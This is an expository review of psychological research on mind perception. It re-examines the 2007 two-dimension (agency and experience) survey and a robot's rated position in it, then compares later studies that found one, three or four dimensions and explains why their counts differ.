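# Perceived Agency and Experience: Where People Place AI Systems, and Whether the Ratings Track What the Systems Can Do

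## What is mind perception, and how did a 2007 survey find two dimensions?

Mind perception means judging whether something has mental capacities, such as planning, remembering or feeling pain. People constantly make these judgments about one another, and they also make them about dogs, infants, gods, companies and machines, often with very little information. Psychologists study mind perception mostly with questionnaires. Respondents answer a series of questions about a target (the person, animal, machine or other thing to judge), and researchers look for patterns in the answers. Each question, called a capacity item, is about a single mental capacity. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to both anthropomorphism (granting humanlike qualities to things that are not human) and dehumanization (denying them to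 people).

The best-known finding in the field is that these judgments fall into two groups. One concerns what a thing can do, which psychologists call agency, and the other concerns what it can feel, which they call experience. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) defines agency as the capacity "to plan and exert self-control" and experience as the capacity to feel and to sense. Adult humans get high scores on both, while robots and software usually get some agency and very little experience. The finding goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page paper in *Science* that reported an online survey in which one of the things rated was a robot.

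Now that machines carry out long tasks on their own, it matters whether the agency people see in a system tracks what it can do. The answer depends largely on what went into the 2007 survey's agency score, so the survey is worth examining closely.

A rating of a mind shows what the rater believes, and that belief can be wrong. People can see feelings where there are none and miss them where they exist. Gray and colleagues open their paper with two thinkers who tie having a mind more closely to how others perceive it. They credit Alan Turing with the view that any computer able to pass for a person has a mind, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the proposal that the beholder's eye defines every mind. The survey makes sense without accepting either view. For example, one of its targets was a man in a persistent vegetative state. The answers of two thousand internet users measure what they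 believed about him, but have no bearing on whether he feels pain.

The distinction between the mental capacities people attribute to something and those it has matters most for phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that thing. The questionnaire records only whether a person believes a robot is conscious, so the score is the same whether or not the belief is true. "Rated agency" and "rated experience" are therefore safer names for the two scores, even where the literature omits "rated."

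### Thirteen targets, one capacity at a time

Gray and colleagues chose 13 targets, which they called characters. Seven were living humans: a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old infant, a 5-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. Three were animals (a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee). The other three were a dead woman, God, and a "sociable robot" named Kismet.

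They also chose 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which target the respondent liked more. Each of these 24 topics had its own survey. A respondent picked one topic, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared the targets on it two at a time. The 13 targets make 78 pairs, and every completed survey covered all of them. For each pair, the respondent saw the two pictures and descriptions side by side and marked a five-point scale that ran from "much more this one" on the left, through "both equally", to "much more this one" on the right. For example, a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee, then compare a frog with God.

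The data set held 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, since anyone could take more than one. That comes to about 187,000 comparisons and an average of 100 surveys per topic. The sample was not at all representative. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), respondents found the survey through links on psychology websites; 64% were female, 78% were white and 70% identified as Christian, with a mean age of 30. The sample's religious makeup presumably affected God's position on the chart.

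Each target appears in 12 comparisons within each survey, and Gray and colleagues then computed its mean relative rating across everyone who took that survey. This produced a table of 13 rows (the targets) and 18 columns (the capacities). The paper's best-known statistics all come from this table, which doesn't show how individual respondents differed.

Each score in the table is relative. Respondents judged whether the robot can plan better than the frog, the dead woman, the infant and the other nine targets, and its planning score is its average standing in those comparisons, not a direct rating of its ability. A different set of targets would have given it a different score. Each person also judged only one capacity, so no one compared capacities with each other. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, based their main criticism on this,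 arguing that the survey led people to think about how the targets resemble and differ from one another. People who ranked the targets for joy produced much the same order as other people who ranked them for pain, but this does not prove that anybody regards joy and pain as closely related capacities.

Respondents saw only a photograph of Kismet and a two-sentence description. The description placed the robot in "a new class of 'sociable' robots" that can engage people in natural interaction. According to the description, Kismet perceives social signals from sound and sight and responds with signals of "his" own, through gaze direction, facial expression, body posture and vocal babbles. The text did not mention memory, plans, goals or thought, but it presented the robot's perception as fact and used a masculine pronoun. Anyone who rated Kismet as able to plan was drawing on the photograph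 or on a general idea of robots.

### From eighteen capacities to two components

The table of 13 targets and 18 capacities is hard to take in by eye, and many of its columns look alike. For example, a target that ranks high for fear tends to rank high for pain too. Principal component analysis uses this overlap to replace many correlated ratings with a few summary scores that keep most of the variation.

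Principal component analysis starts by computing the correlation between every pair of capacities across the 13 targets, which gives an 18-by-18 grid. It then finds the weighted sum of the 18 capacities on which the targets differ most, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier components. This continues until no variation is left.

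Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for. The analysis puts all 18 capacities on the same scale, so each contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 18. In the 2007 data, the two largest components have eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46. Dividing by 18 gives 88% and 8% of the variation, or about 96% together (the paper gives 97%).

A single number per target, roughly its overall amount of mind, accounts for 88% of the differences in the table. The statistical case for a second dimension rests entirely on another 8%. Researchers have disputed the number of dimensions since the 2007 survey, with Tzelios and colleagues arguing for one and Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, arguing for three.

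Gray and colleagues kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, a common rule of thumb that Malle traces to Kaiser in 1960. The rationale is that a component that explains less variance than a single item does not summarize anything. Malle points out that the rule tends to keep too many components when there are many items. With so few targets, the rule is even easier to meet. Thirteen targets allow at most 12 components with any variation, and 18 units of variance spread over 12 components average 1.5 each, so a table of random numbers with these dimensions would also produce several eigenvalues above 1. A better argument for the small component is that it accounts for 1.46 of the 2.15 units left by the large one, or about two thirds, whereas random variation would be spread more evenly.

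After keeping two components, Gray and colleagues rotated them. If the components are the axes of a graph and each capacity is a dot, the dot's coordinates are its loadings. A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a component when the components are uncorrelated, as they are here. Rotation turns the axes around the origin and leaves the dots where they are. Each dot stays the same distance from the origin, so the two axes together explain as much of the variance in each capacity as before, but the share explained by each axis changes. Gray and colleagues used varimax rotation, which picks the angle at which each capacity lies as close as possible to one axis and as far as possible from the other.

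These are the loadings after rotation, from the supplement, with the gap between the two worked out in the last column:

| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency | Experience minus agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | +.82 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | +.62 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | +.48 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 | +.34 |
| Rage | .78 | .58 | +.20 |
| Desire | .76 | .64 | +.12 |
| Personality | .72 | .68 | +.04 |
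| Consciousness | .71 | .69 | +.02 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 | +.02 |
| Embarrassment | .70 | .65 | +.05 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 | +.07 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | −.79 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 | −.58 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 | −.58 |
| Emotion recognition | .54 | .83 | −.29 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 | −.27 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 | −.08 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 | −.05 |

A squared loading is the share of an item's variation that a component accounts for, so adding up the squared loadings in a column gives the component's total in the same units as an eigenvalue. The totals are 8.73 for experience and 8.57 for agency, each 48% of the maximum of 18. The two components previously accounted for 88% and 8%, so they now look equally important even though the data have not changed.

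The published loadings are also enough to undo the rotation. Multiplying each item's two loadings together and adding up the products gives 7.18. The average of the two sums of squared loadings, 8.73 and 8.57, is 8.65. Adding and subtracting 7.18 gives 15.83 and 1.47, which match the unrotated solution's published eigenvalues of 15.85 and 1.46 up to rounding. The angle between the rotated and unrotated solutions is almost exactly 45 degrees.

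When the rotation is undone, every capacity loads heavily on the large component, including hunger (.80), self-control (.81) and consciousness (.99), so this component amounts to "how much mind". On the small component, hunger loads +.58, self-control −.56 and consciousness practically zero. It contrasts creatures that hunger with creatures that restrain themselves, and could be called "what sort of mind". The same 13 targets can therefore be described equally accurately by *how much mind, and of what sort* or by *how much feeling, and how much doing*. Gray and colleagues chose the second description, which is easier to interpret, as most researchers would, but it does not fit the data any better.

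The rotation has also led to a persistent misreading. The paper attributes 88% of the variance to the component it calls Experience and 8% to the one it calls Agency, but those percentages belong to the unrotated components, which don't correspond to experience and agency. An economist writing at Econlib (2017) concluded from the paper's sentence that the experience factor explains 88% of the variance, with agency "a remote second". Five years after the survey, Gray and Wegner cited it for the claim that experience often accounts for more variance than agency when people ascribe minds, though they also cited another of their papers as a contrast. The survey doesn't support that claim, because on the rotated loadings the two dimensions account for roughly equal shares of the variance.

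Of the 18 capacities, consciousness fits the two labels least well. The paper lists it among the 11 experience items, but it loads .71 on experience and .69 on agency, so a margin of .02 decided its placement. Pride has the same two loadings, and eight of the 18 items load at least .60 on both components. Malle cites these eight items as a reason to doubt how clearly the two dimensions separate. The wording of the consciousness item is also a problem. Respondents judged which target was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", and a person can easily grant that a target is aware of things while denying that there is anything it is like to be that target, so an answer to this item is not a clear judgment about phenomenal consciousness.

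### What the agency score contains

The seven capacities on the agency list, from highest to lowest loading, are self-control (.97), morality (.93), memory (.91), emotion recognition (.83), planning (.82), communication (.74) and thought (.73).

Planning ranks fifth of the seven agency items, though someone who knows the word "agency" from engineering or philosophy would probably expect planning and acting to come first. It is also the only item that mentions goals: respondents judged which target was more capable of making plans and working toward a goal. Self-control defines the dimension best, and the survey described it as restraint "over desires, emotions, or impulses". This is an odd thing to ask about a machine, because if a robot has no impulses, one respondent could reasonably say that it controls them perfectly and another that it has nothing to control. The morality item concerns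 telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, and the emotion recognition item concerns understanding how others feel. Malle calls the highest-loading agency items heterogeneous and observes that memory, morality and emotion recognition are "less obviously agentic" than planning and self-control. That seems right, and the list as a whole describes something close to a responsible adult.

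Later papers have not always used "agency" in the survey's sense. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) defines agency as an autonomous, or at least partly independent, capacity for goal-directed action, and cites the 2007 survey as one of its two sources for the definition. This is much narrower than what the survey measured and closer to goal-directed capability, which is how well a system, as measured on tasks, selects and sustains actions that bring about a goal. Only one of the survey's seven agency items clearly overlaps with goal-directed capability.

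Gray and colleagues estimated the scores by regression, so a target's agency score is a weighted sum of its standing on all 18 capacities, including the experience items. The weights, calculated from the published table of loadings, are +.31 for self-control, +.24 for both morality and memory, +.14 for planning and +.06 for thought, but −.24 for hunger, −.17 for fear and −.12 for pain. A target's agency score therefore goes up if respondents think it cannot get hungry. A target that stands 1.5 standard deviations below the average on hunger gains about .37 of a standard deviation in agency from that item alone.

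This follows from requiring the two scores to be uncorrelated when the underlying ratings are strongly correlated, and is not a mistake. The loadings imply a correlation of about .83 between planning and pain across the 13 targets (.55 × .89 + .82 × .41), so the targets that people rated as good planners were mostly the ones they rated as capable of suffering. To produce an agency score uncorrelated with the experience score, the calculation has to subtract some of the ratings for capacities like pain from the ratings for capacities like planning.

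Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, the university's own account of the study at the time, claims that the dimensions are independent. The method affects how to interpret this claim, because it guarantees zero correlation between the scores. The data do show that certain targets sit far from the diagonal. The infant scored high on experience and low on agency, and God scored the reverse. Without those two and the robot, the remaining targets would fall much closer to a single path from the fetus to the adult.

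### Where the robot landed

Gray and colleagues published the targets' positions as a scatter plot, with experience on one axis and agency on the other, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Neither the paper nor the supplement lists the coordinates, so descriptions of the robot's position rely on reading the plot.

Accounts of where the 2007 survey placed the robot broadly agree. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) puts its agency between that of the young chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's. *Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) puts it below the human adults on both dimensions and above the baby, the "monkey" and the dog on agency. This reading has some authority because Daniel Wegner co-wrote both that paper and the 2007 survey. An economist writing at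 Econlib focused on experience and found the robot "virtually at 0", lower than the dead woman. Only God was also at the bottom. Every living creature on the chart was at the midpoint or above, with the fetus and the man in a vegetative state at roughly .5.

Respondents attributed almost no experience to the robot, rating it far below both the frog and an early-stage fetus.

Papers usually describe the robot's 2007 agency score as moderate. Ladak and colleagues call it "a moderate degree of agency", Broadbent and colleagues a moderate amount, and Weisman and colleagues "middling". *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* also describes the robot as having moderate agency and low experience. This is a fair description of the robot's rank, since the adults and the girl scored above it, while the chimpanzee, the dog and the infant scored below it.

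"Moderate" is a shakier description of how much agency the robot was rated as having. Broadbent and colleagues note, as most summaries do not, that the dead woman was the target closest to the robot on the chart. God also scored near zero on experience but had a great deal of agency, so the robot's agency score is almost certainly closer to the dead woman's than to God's. According to the Harvard account, respondents attributed neither dimension to the dead woman. "Moderate" can mean lower-middle, but a reader who pictures the robot halfway between a corpse and a competent adult is probably placing it too high.

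The scale also calls for care, because zero and one on these axes mark positions relative to the 13 targets. In the planning survey, the robot was compared with targets that included a fetus, a frog, an infant, a corpse and a man whose description mentions severe brain damage and no purposeful movement. A respondent could rate Kismet above all five and still think it can hardly plan at all. The negative weights on hunger, fear and pain will also have raised the robot's agency score by some amount, given its low position on experience. Gray and colleagues published no ratings for single capacities, so we can't tell how much of the score came from those weights, how much from memory and how much from planning. "Moderate agency" therefore describes the robot's place on the chart, but it doesn't show that people in 2007 thought robots were moderately good at planning or at anything else in particular.

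Ratings of the robot also varied a little with politics. Republicans attributed less agency than Democrats did to the robot, the girl, the chimpanzee and the woman. Gray and colleagues ran 234 such comparisons, crossing nine characteristics of respondents with the 13 targets and the two dimensions, and 23 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 12 at the 5% level, so some of the 23 are likely to be noise. The pattern for religion looks coherent, though. People with stronger belief in an afterlife saw more agency in God and less in the man, the woman, the girl, the infant, themselves, the dog and the chimpanzee.

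### Moral agents and moral patients

The survey mattered in moral psychology because it linked its two dimensions to an old distinction between moral agents and moral patients, which Gray and colleagues credit to Aristotle. Moral agents can do right or wrong, and moral patients can have right or wrong done to them. A healthy adult is both. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, which is why people object to hurting infants but don't prosecute them.

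The six surveys of personal judgments used the same 78 comparisons as the others. In one, respondents imagined that both targets had caused a person's death and said which deserved punishment more. In another, they imagined having to harm one of the two and said which they would find more painful to harm. Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each target and correlated the averages with the two scores from the chart.

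| Judgment | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment for causing a death | .82 | .22 |
| More painful to harm | .26 | .85 |

The difference within each row was statistically significant (z = 2.86 for punishment and 2.10 for harm). The other four judgments were whom respondents liked, whom they would save from destruction, whom they would make happy and who has a soul. These correlated with both dimensions, at between .38 and .72. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to moral agency, and so to responsibility, while experience is linked to moral patiency, and so to rights and privileges. In the Harvard account, Kurt Gray said that people who think a man in a vegetative state has feelings will find it wrong to withdraw his life support, but will find it less troubling if he seems to be "just a lump of firing neurons".

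The crossing pattern is striking, and it makes intuitive sense. How much it establishes is another matter.

The link between agency and punishment is partly built into the agency score. Morality, defined as telling right from wrong and trying to do what is right, is one of the seven agency items and has the second-highest loading. Courts and parents hold people responsible when they could tell right from wrong. A score that includes that judgment would almost certainly predict who deserves punishment, so the correlation of .82 is weak evidence about whether planning or memory would predict it on their own. The harm question has a different weakness, because it measures how painful harming a target would be *for the respondent*. That is a sensible stand-in for moral concern, but squeamishness and affection would also raise the ratings. A person may find it harder to hurt a puppy than a stranger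 without believing that the puppy has the stronger moral claim.

These are also correlations between averages, and the people who judged punishment were mostly not the ones who judged planning or pain. Targets with high average ratings for agency also had high average ratings for deserving punishment. A particular person who sees unusual agency in a robot may well be unusually ready to blame it, but testing that requires a study in which the same people make both judgments.

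More than two thousand respondents make each target's average quite precise, but every correlation in the paper, including those used in the principal component analysis, rests on only 13 data points. If the 13 targets are treated as a random draw from all the things people might judge, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of .49 to .94 around the .82 correlation between punishment and agency. For punishment and experience, the correlation is .22 and the interval runs from −.38 to .69, so a sizeable relationship would not be surprising in another set of targets. However, Gray and colleagues chose the targets themselves, and only one was a machine. Extreme cases like God and a corpse also have great leverage over a correlation computed from so few points, so removing one could shift the figures noticeably in either direction.

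## Are there really two dimensions?

The 2007 result came from one set of 13 targets, one list of 18 capacities and one way of asking. Researchers have since repeated the survey, altered it and run rival versions, and have found one, two, three or four dimensions. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers analyzed the answers, so respondents disagree less than the different counts suggest.

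### The survey repeated

Weisman and colleagues repeated the 2007 study before running their own and also found two dimensions. They recruited 248 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the original design but cut the descriptions to a few words, so participants did not read about Kismet's social perception. Each capacity had 10 to 17 judges, compared with an average of 100 in 2007. To count as a dimension, a component needed an eigenvalue above 1 and had to explain more than 5% of the variance. Two components met both criteria, and after rotation they explained 42% and 39% of the variance.

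The capacities divided much as they had in 2007, except that pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from the experience list to the agency list. All four had originally loaded at .58 or more on both dimensions. The order within the agency list changed more. Planning and thought now had the highest loadings, while self-control, which had defined the dimension in 2007, fell to tenth of eleven. Some of this change is probably noise, because each capacity had so few judges, but it is a reason not to treat any one item as the essence of agency.

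Weisman and colleagues then ran the same paired comparisons with 40 capacities and 549 people. They again found two dimensions, which explained 34% and 29% of the variance. Telling right from wrong now topped the agency list, which also included recognizing someone, working toward a goal, doing computations and even seeing things, while pain, fear and hunger topped the experience list. More than doubling the number of capacities did not produce a third dimension, as long as respondents still compared pairs of targets on a single capacity.

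A Japanese version changed more of the 2007 study's design. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 adults aged 17 to 75 to rate seven targets, presented only in words: an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. Each person rated every target on all 18 of the 2007 capacities. Two components had eigenvalues above 1, explaining 63.4% and 12.3% of the variance, and Takahashi and colleagues named them experience and agency.

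The names "experience" and "agency" don't fit the loadings well. All 18 capacities load between .62 and .89 on the component called experience, and consciousness loads most strongly, ahead of hunger and pain. On the component called agency, planning loads at +.59 and hunger at −.57. The squared loadings in each column sum to 11.4 and 2.2, the published eigenvalues, so these must be the unrotated components. In the 2007 data, the unrotated components amounted to "how much mind" and "what sort of mind", and the same reading works here. Something that plans but never gets hungry can score higher on the second component than an adult who plans and gets hungry. The Japanese survey is good evidence that two components turn up outside North America, but its "agency" is a different quantity from the 2007 one.

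The same respondents also rated each target on 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm. Takahashi and colleagues wanted to measure people's impressions, because they suspected that people asked whether a robot can feel hunger would just report what they know about machines. They again kept two components, "emotion" and "intelligence", which correlated at .80 and .75 with the two from the capacity questions. They set aside a third, with an eigenvalue of 1.0, because it correlated with neither capacity component. The "emotion" component may measure how favourably people regard a target as much as how much they think it feels, because the adjectives that load highest on it are nice (.87), positive (.86) and kind (.85), while emotional loads at .73.

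### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues accept that the 2007 dimensions describe how people rank different beings, but not that they describe how people divide up mental life. To find those divisions, a researcher needs to ask each person about many capacities of the same target. The answers show, for example, whether people who say a beetle can feel pain are also more likely to say it can feel joy.

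Each respondent rated one target on all 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"), except in the third study. The first study had 405 respondents and used a beetle and a robot because people disagree about both. Nearly everyone thinks a human adult can feel pain, and an item that everyone answers the same way cannot correlate with anything. The second study repeated the procedure with 406 respondents. In the third, each person rated the beetle and the robot side by side (the paper gives its size as 200 in one place and 400 in another). The fourth had 431 respondents and 21 targets, from a stapler and a microbe up to a chimpanzee and a human adult.

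They analysed the answers with factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that models only the variation the items share and leaves out whatever is peculiar to each one. A factor had to pass the two tests from their repeat of the 2007 survey and also be the strongest factor for at least one capacity. Exactly three factors passed in every study. They called them body, heart and mind:

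- Body (35 to 40% of the variance) covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and also having free will.
- Heart (26 to 31%) covers embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint.
- Mind (16 to 20%) covers remembering, recognizing someone, seeing, hearing, making choices and working toward a goal.

This scheme divides the 2007 agency items among mind, heart and body. Memory, communication and working toward a goal load on mind, while morality, self-restraint and understanding others' feelings load on heart. Having thoughts loads on heart in two of the four studies and on body in the other two. Across the four studies, working toward a goal loads between .57 and .67 on mind, and telling right from wrong loads between .54 and .81 on heart. The scheme also divides experience into bodily sensations, emotions and perceptions.

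The same three factors appeared when people rated a beetle and a robot and when they rated 21 targets, but some items moved between factors. In the first study, "doing computations" loaded −.73 on body. Robots compute and beetles get hungry, so the item mostly marked which of the two a person was rating. With 21 targets, computing moved to heart (.51), while joy, happiness and love moved from heart to body, presumably because the list now included dogs and elephants.

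Weisman and colleagues preregistered a plan to analyse the beetle and robot ratings separately. They dropped it as "fundamentally flawed" because an analysis of beetle ratings alone can only find dimensions on which people disagree about beetles. That objection is fair, but their pooled analysis has the opposite problem because it includes the differences between beetles and robots that they had set out to avoid. When they did run the separate analyses, the most reliable result was a split between emotional and perceptual capacities, which still counts against a single experience dimension.

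### Malle's three dimensions and the use of parallel analysis

Malle independently arrived at three dimensions, and paid more attention to how many to keep. The usual alternative to keeping every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1 is the scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The researcher draws a straight line through the small eigenvalues and keeps the dimensions above it, but two people can easily draw that line in different places.

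Malle used parallel analysis instead. The researcher starts with a table of ratings, with one row per respondent and one column per capacity, and shuffles each column separately. Each capacity keeps its own set of ratings, but the pain rating in a given row now comes from a different person than the fear rating beside it, so any remaining correlation between columns is due to chance. Repeating the shuffle hundreds of times and computing the eigenvalues each time gives the typical size of the first, second and third eigenvalues when the ratings have no underlying structure. The researcher keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue is at least as large as the typical shuffled eigenvalue of the same rank.

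The choice of rule made a large difference in Malle's studies, especially where the list of capacities was long.

| Malle's study | What people judged | Respondents | Capacities | Count by eigenvalue above 1 or scree plot | Count by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What one of 16 agents can do | 148 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | What an adult, a toddler, a cat or a home robot can do | 415 | 54 | 5 | 3 |
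| 3a | What they want a home robot to be able to do | 100 | 60 | 6 to 13 | 3 to 4 |
| 3b | The same | 99 | 41 | 5 to 8 | 2 to 3 |
| 4, first group | What an adult, a toddler, a home robot or a military robot can do | 304 | 42 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| 4, second group | What they want a home or military robot to be able to do | 159 | 42 | 6 to 8 | 3 |

Malle called the three dimensions affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. Affect covers hunger, pain, anger and joy, and is close to the 2007 experience dimension. Moral and mental regulation combines having values, shame and deserving praise with deliberating, choosing and planning. Reality interaction covers perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. Malle interprets the last two dimensions as the halves of the old agency dimension. When he allowed the dimensions to correlate in the first study, those two correlated at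 .42, while affect correlated only weakly with either (.21 and .18).

Malle matches his dimensions one to one with body, heart and mind, but he disputes the names. Almost half of the body items are basic emotions, such as feeling calm, angry or safe, and heart includes thoughts, intentions and self-restraint. Malle also cites Kozak, Marsh and Wegner, who found three dimensions (emotion, intention and cognition) in 2006 using just ten items, a year before Daniel Wegner co-authored the famous two-dimensional account.

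Parallel analysis did not always determine the number of components. In the second group of the fourth study it gave three, but these mixed items that had stayed separate everywhere else, so Malle added components until he could interpret the result, which took five. Affect had split into negative and positive social feelings, and moral judgment had separated from understanding other people. The five components may accurately describe what people want from robots, as opposed to what they believe about them. But Malle's judgment of what was meaningful decided the number, as it had in study 3b, where he passed over a two-component solution as hard to interpret.

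### The case for a single dimension

Tzelios and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used too few targets, so they chose 40, split roughly equally among humans, animals and other things. These included a fertilized egg, a murderer, bacteria, a court of law, Google and Siri, and a final study added three more humans. The respondents were Australian psychology students, in groups of 37, 39, 38 and 156. Every student rated every target on every capacity, which limited the list to nine capacities in the first study and six in each of the others. With 40 targets, even six capacities meant 240 ratings per person.

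The researchers averaged the ratings across students and used nine methods to count the dimensions. To see how stable the counts were, they resampled the students 500 times with replacement and counted again each time. One dimension was the most frequent answer in 34 of the 36 combinations of study and method. A single component accounted for 84.8%, 83.3%, 82.2% and 79.7% of the variance in the four studies. Rocks, chairs and dead people were at one end of this component and human adults at the other.

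These figures look much like the 2007 ones. Before rotation, the largest component in the 2007 data accounted for 88% of the variance, so the survey that popularized two dimensions had a more dominant single component than the studies that argue for one dimension. The two teams found similar patterns in their averaged ratings but used different thresholds for counting a second dimension.

The near-unanimity of the nine methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because some of them had almost no chance of giving a different answer. The broken-stick rule, for example, compares the components with the pieces of a stick broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. A second component counts only if its share of the variance is larger than the second-longest piece's average share of the stick. With six capacities, that threshold is 24%. The first component in the six-capacity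 studies explained between 80% and 83% of the variance, which left at most about 20% for all the others, so no second component could have passed, however meaningful. In the nine-capacity study, the threshold was 20% and only 15% of the variance remained.

Parallel analysis, Malle's preferred rule, has the same weakness when one component is very large. Applied to the original 2007 averages, it would have kept one dimension, because the second-largest component in a table of random numbers of the same size would normally exceed the 1.46 of the real one. A second dimension could account for most of the variance left by the first, as this one did, and still fail the test. These rules show that the second dimension is minor in the averages, but they don't show that it is absent.

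Tzelios and colleagues themselves concede that their capacities "may not comprehensively capture the breadth and complexity of mental life" and that a longer list might change the structure. Their middle studies used six capacities, three from each side of the 2007 chart: memory, self-control, morality, hunger, pain and desire. This list omitted perception and the social emotions, so neither of the three-dimensional models could have appeared.

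### Other countries and children's minds

Most of this work used North American adults or students. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, compared 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students with two groups in Fiji, 77 indigenous iTaukei villagers and 214 Fijians of Indian descent. Many iTaukei hold that it is impolite, or impossible, to say what is in another person's mind. Participants rated "most people" on 18 capacities adapted from the 2007 list, then rated God on the same capacities in comparison with most people. The researchers analysed the ratings of people and of God separately, and used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors.

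The North Americans' answers gave two factors, agency and experience, for both people and God, with small changes such as joy loading slightly more on agency. The Fijians' answers about people gave three factors, because agency split into one factor for awareness, knowing right from wrong, understanding others' feelings and remembering, and another for planning and thinking. Their answers about God also gave three factors, but here experience split instead of agency, with hunger, fear and wanting possessions in one factor and anger, pride and embarrassment in the other.

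The Fijian factor structure is fragile. Only two capacities load on the planning factor above Willard and McNamara's cut-off of .30, planning at .70 and thinking at .40, and they had lowered the cut-off to that level because the Fijian correlations were weak. They suggest that people unused to questionnaires may have given noisier answers. The iTaukei group was too small to analyse alone, so the factors mostly describe Fijians of Indian descent. Still, the correlation between the two halves of agency supports a difference between the populations. It was .73 among the American adults, .53 among the Canadian students, .34 among Fijians of Indian descent and about zero among the iTaukei, so a single agency score loses little information about the American adults but a good deal about the iTaukei.

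Tzelios and colleagues note that when researchers studied 23 capacities in several countries, the three dimensions of body, heart and mind held in the American sample but less well elsewhere. The study included 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Among both adults and children in all five countries, answers about cognitive abilities separated from answers about bodily sensations. Some groups treated emotions as belonging with the body, some with the mind, and some as a separate category. American children seem to acquire the three-way scheme fairly early, by the ages of seven to nine according to Weisman, Dweck and Markman.

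Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025), in *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, had 301 American adults rate newborns, nine-month-olds and five-year-olds on 60 capacities, from 0 to 100. Parallel analysis gave four factors, which they called bodily sensation, negative affect, social connection, and cognition and control. Respondents thought newborns had nearly full bodily sensation and almost no cognition and control. The cognition and control factor includes planning, having goals and reasoning, but also self-control, telling right from wrong, guilt, embarrassment and pride. It therefore combines most of the agency capacities that Weisman's earlier studies had separated, and adds some social emotions.

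*Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of six countries that found only two dimensions in these beliefs. People expected perceptual abilities to emerge early and reflective and evaluative abilities later. Meng, one of the researchers, cautioned that six countries cannot show whether the pattern is universal.

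### Why the counts differ

Suppose people rate a rock, a mouse and a human adult on their capacity for pain and for memory. On average, the rock scores zero on both, the mouse scores higher and the adult scores highest, so the average pain and memory ratings correlate almost perfectly across the three targets. But the two ratings can be unrelated among people rating the mouse, because those who think it feels a lot of pain may be no more likely than the others to think it has a good memory.

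Both patterns are present in any survey with several targets, and they add up. If the same number of people rate each target, then

covariance of pain and memory = covariance of the target averages + average covariance within targets.

The covariance between two rating scales (their correlation before standardizing) has two parts, one from differences between targets and one from differences between respondents. The 2007 survey and Tzelios and colleagues averaged over respondents, which leaves only differences between targets. Willard and McNamara analyzed each target separately, which leaves only differences between respondents. The other studies kept both, in proportions that depend on how unlike the targets were.

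| Study | Respondents | Targets | Capacities | Rule | What varied in the analysis | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 survey | 2,040 internet users | 13 | 18 | Eigenvalue above 1 | Target averages | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, 2007 design | 248 and 549 US adults | 13 | 18 and 40 | Eigenvalue above 1, over 5% of variance | Target averages | 2 |
| Tzelios and colleagues | 37 to 156 students | 40 or 43 | 6 or 9 | Nine methods | Target averages | 1 |
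| Takahashi and colleagues | 500 Japanese adults | 7 | 18 | Eigenvalue above 1 | Targets and respondents | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, own design | About 400 US adults in most studies | 2 or 21 | 40 | As above, and strongest for at least one item | Targets and respondents | 3 |
| Malle, beliefs about what agents can do | 148 to 415 | 4 or 16 | 28 to 54 | Parallel analysis | Targets and respondents | 3 |
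| Willard and McNamara, North America | 388 | 1 at a time | 18 | Parallel analysis | Respondents | 2 |
| Willard and McNamara, Fiji | 291 | 1 at a time | 18 | Parallel analysis | Respondents | 3 |
| Weisman and colleagues, children's minds | 301 and 304 US adults | 3 or 13 ages | 60 or 20 | Parallel analysis | Targets and respondents | 4 |

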